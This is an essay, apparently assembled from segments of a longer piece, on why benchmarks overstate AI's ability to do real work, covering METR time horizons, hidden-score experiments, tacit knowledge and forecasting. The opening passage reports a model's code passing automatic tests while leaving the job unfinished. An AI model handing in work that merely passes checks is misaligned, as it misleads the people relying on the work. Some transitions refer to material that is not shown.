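AI can also pass an automatic check while leaving much of the job unfinished. In 2025 METR gave 18 real programming tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation. That model is long out of date, but benchmarks that count only test results can still overstate how much of a job AI can complete.

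Jaffe and Sherburn ran the most direct experiment on this question. In four of their tasks, they hid the score from the model and did not explain how they calculated it.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost half of their efficiency or a little more. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have lost as much. The newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score and about 9.5 times as efficient without it. If the claim meant that AI improves only where a computer marks the work, the newer model's advantage should have been much smaller without the score.

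Hidden scores are still a mild difficulty, since a score existed and both models could build substitutes for it. In law or management, people may never agree on what the score should be. The trouble a mistake causes also matters. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shop online. Mistakes in a report are easier to handle because a reader can skip a bad paragraph, whereas a wrong purchase has to be returned.

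### Long, messy projects

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how large a job AI can handle. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the system succeeds, *t* is the time an expert needs, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* = *h*.

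Faisal (2026), citing *The Information*, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months among the leading models. Taken at face value, these figures refute the claim that AI can't do long projects.

METR cautions that a week-long horizon does not mean the system works for a week, since AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also means that the system fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The fitted curve then has a slope *b* of about 0.86, and the system reaches 98% reliability only on tasks that take an expert about 26 minutes. Even that figure assumes that the curve holds at very high reliability, and METR has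 far too few tasks to check this.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each one is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and that AI did worse on the messier ones. In January 2026 one of the measure's designers listed further limits in a note for METR (2026):

- Horizons on tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. For making coffee in a real kitchen, one model's horizon was about two minutes.
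- Most projects that take people months involve other people, but no task in the set includes a conversation with a person.
- Companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, so the models may have practised on very similar problems.
- The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes.

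The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could make any single horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

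Figures from inside AI companies look far less impressive. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026) compares such figures with the METR trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extending the trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. The horizon measured in OpenAI's own work is about 12 minutes, and the one at Google is about 9 minutes, so the trend gives figures 133 and 177 times as long.

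Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated METR's measurements for these models from an index of general capability rather than using the measurements themselves. The ratios of 133 and 177 also compare the best models anywhere with the ones each company was using. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks that researchers give an agent may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to do, but these problems don't easily explain a factor of 33.

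It also suggests that length is not the main difficulty. Agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of the tasks that take hours, yet they fall short of 80% reliability on tasks much longer than 12 minutes. If length were the main difficulty, they should be very reliable on short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the real obstacle is learning. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play, but no set of notes would ever be good enough. A language model is in a similar position because its weights normally stay fixed after training, and it carries experience from one job to the next mainly as text.

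Within a single project, models have become better at building on what they find. Jaffe and Sherburn report that 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. But a new employee learns a job over months, and nobody seems to have a good measure of learning over that long a period.

Cotra thinks a company could train a system, in simulations and on the company's own work, to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The public would then see little until the system was ready. She asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, buy things and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. As of September 2026, OpenAI's staff were still making the main decisions.

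### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In 2014 Autor argued that people understand judgment and common sense only tacitly. A newer version of this argument concerns what people know about their own workplace. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code, all of which its tasks leave out. It therefore advises comparing AI with a new hire or a freelancer rather than with someone who knows the project.

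When METR had contractors fix faults in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. An AI system that matches a contractor on a five-hour job is therefore doing what a regular maintainer could do in about 17 minutes to an hour.

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on the same large projects for years. They expected AI tools to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the tools. Several programmers knew things about their projects that the AI could not find out. The tools have improved a great deal since then. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

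"Unwritten" knowledge includes both facts that people could explain but haven't been asked about and skills that they can't explain. An office manager may know, for example, that one supplier always puts the wrong reference number on its invoices. Polanyi's cyclist has the second kind of knowledge, because he could not explain how he stays upright even if somebody asked. Most of the examples people give about offices seem to be of the first kind. An AI system with access to the company's messages could find many of these facts, and could ask about the rest, as a new employee does. If so, whether this knowledge remains hard for AI depends mostly on whether AI can learn on the job and on how much a company is willing to let it read.

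In late 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The result fits the claim about unwritten knowledge, but it fits the other three claims equally well.

### Which reasons have failed before

People have given three types of reason for expecting work to stay human, and they have very different records.

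| Reason | Earlier examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state the rule | Translation, recognising pictures, driving | It held while programmers wrote the rules, and failed once machines learned from examples |
| Data or feedback is scarce | Rare situations on the road, household repairs | It delayed machines by years, and in homes it still does |
| People want a human to decide | Reading scans, running companies | It has mostly held, but it limits use and not capability |

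The claim about unwritten knowledge repeats the mistake economists made about the left turn if it means that AI can't do something because no one can explain how it is done. The claim is much stronger if it means that the knowledge appears in no data at all, because a system that learns from examples would then have none to learn from.

The claims that research, unchecked work and long projects will remain hard for AI rest mainly on the scarcity of feedback. Scarce feedback has been the best predictor of what AI will find hard, but a poor predictor of what it will never do. Waymo, for example, eventually collected enough rare situations, though this took years. Feedback on a five-year research programme is even scarcer, but Jaffe and Sherburn's hidden-score experiment suggests that some skill carries over from problems where feedback is plentiful.

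A preference for human decisions is not evidence of what AI can or cannot do, and it may be less stable than it looks. Cotra imagines chief executives who keep the title but have to accept AI's decisions because every competitor does. Narayanan agrees that companies are heading that way, but expects the change to take decades.

### A growth estimate built on present abilities

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out the calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

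- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
- It would be worth automating 23% of those. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- Automation would save 30% of the labour cost of each such task.
- Labour makes up about half of the total cost.

The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% in ten years.

Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for improved versions of the language models of the time, but objects that AI will learn to do things it can't do at all today. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and 70% of those were worth automating, the same formula would give 6.3%, nine times as much. The 60% and 70% are invented, but they show that the result depends almost entirely on whether the first two inputs stay the same.

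Past lists of AI's abilities support Erdil. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It left out answering questions, drawing pictures, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most nine years later. Erdil is less fair to Frey and Osborne. He quotes them as if they thought computers would always need explicit rules, but much of their paper argued the opposite.

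For tasks at which AI still fails completely, Erdil suggests basing forecasts on the human brain, which proves that the task is possible. As in his essay on Moravec's paradox, he argues that computers now have enough calculating power and lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that the required amount is equally likely to fall in any power of ten in between. If developers multiply their total by 1,000 by 2030, they cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this because the model may be wrong, and gets about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. This estimate does not yet allow for several advantages that engineers have over evolution.

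The 10% estimate is no more solid than Acemoglu's 0.7%. It assumes that every power of ten is equally likely, which nobody knows, and a different assumption would give a very different answer. The argument is useful mainly as a reason not to put the chance at zero. Events have not yet refuted Acemoglu. His forecast runs to 2034 and amounts to about 0.07% a year, which is far too small to see in the growth figures of 2025 and 2026. But anyone who used the same method to forecast capabilities rather than growth would have failed to predict what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

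### Judging everything by what can be checked

The opposite error is to assume that AI will soon be good at everything because it has become very good at what we can measure. Some of AI's founders made this mistake with chess, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes researchers who still generalise from chess and other closed domains to running a company or a government.

Success at mathematics is a far better sign of general ability than success at chess, since the program that won at chess could do nothing else, while the models that prove theorems also write software and essays. But benchmark results can still lead people to overestimate AI. A benchmark needs a score, so its designers prefer tasks with clear answers, and developers can train on the same kinds of task. Both effects make AI look better on tests than at work, and Naam's comparison suggests that the difference can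 be very large.

Work that AI does badly also limits the benefit from work it does well. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a project by a factor of *k*, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose half of a research project consists of programming and other checkable work, and AI does that half ten times as fast. The whole project then goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before to decide what to study and what the results mean. If 90% of the work were checkable, the limit would be a factor of ten. Forecasters who expect AI research to accelerate sharply soon and those who expect it to stall may agree about what AI can do today but disagree about how much of the research is checkable.

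### Two experts and one precise question

P versus NP, by contrast, is a precisely defined question, namely whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There is a prize for the answer, a computer can check a proof, and nearly all specialists expect the answer to be no, written P ≠ NP.

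The October result on 3-SAT did not settle whether P equals NP. A method that takes 2^√*n* steps, for example, would be fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for a puzzle with 10,000 choices. A method that takes *n*³ steps would need only 10¹² for the same puzzle.

Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow have spent their careers on such questions, and both believe that P ≠ NP. On 25 November 2026, two days after the release of AI proofs of an algebraic counterpart to the conjecture, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt in his bones, for the first time, "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in December, Fortnow (2026) kept to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

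Aaronson and Fortnow had seen the same results, but Aaronson gave more weight to how many old problems in the field had been solved within weeks, and Fortnow to the lack of any good approach to this one. Researchers including Aaronson had already proved that several familiar kinds of argument can't settle the question, so a proof probably needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Trends are a poor guide to when someone will have that idea. The fact that no one can see it coming is also a poor guide, because no one could see solutions coming for many of the problems AI solved in 2026.

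Aaronson gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong by a missed deadline. Fortnow's forecast will be wrong if a proof appears in his lifetime.
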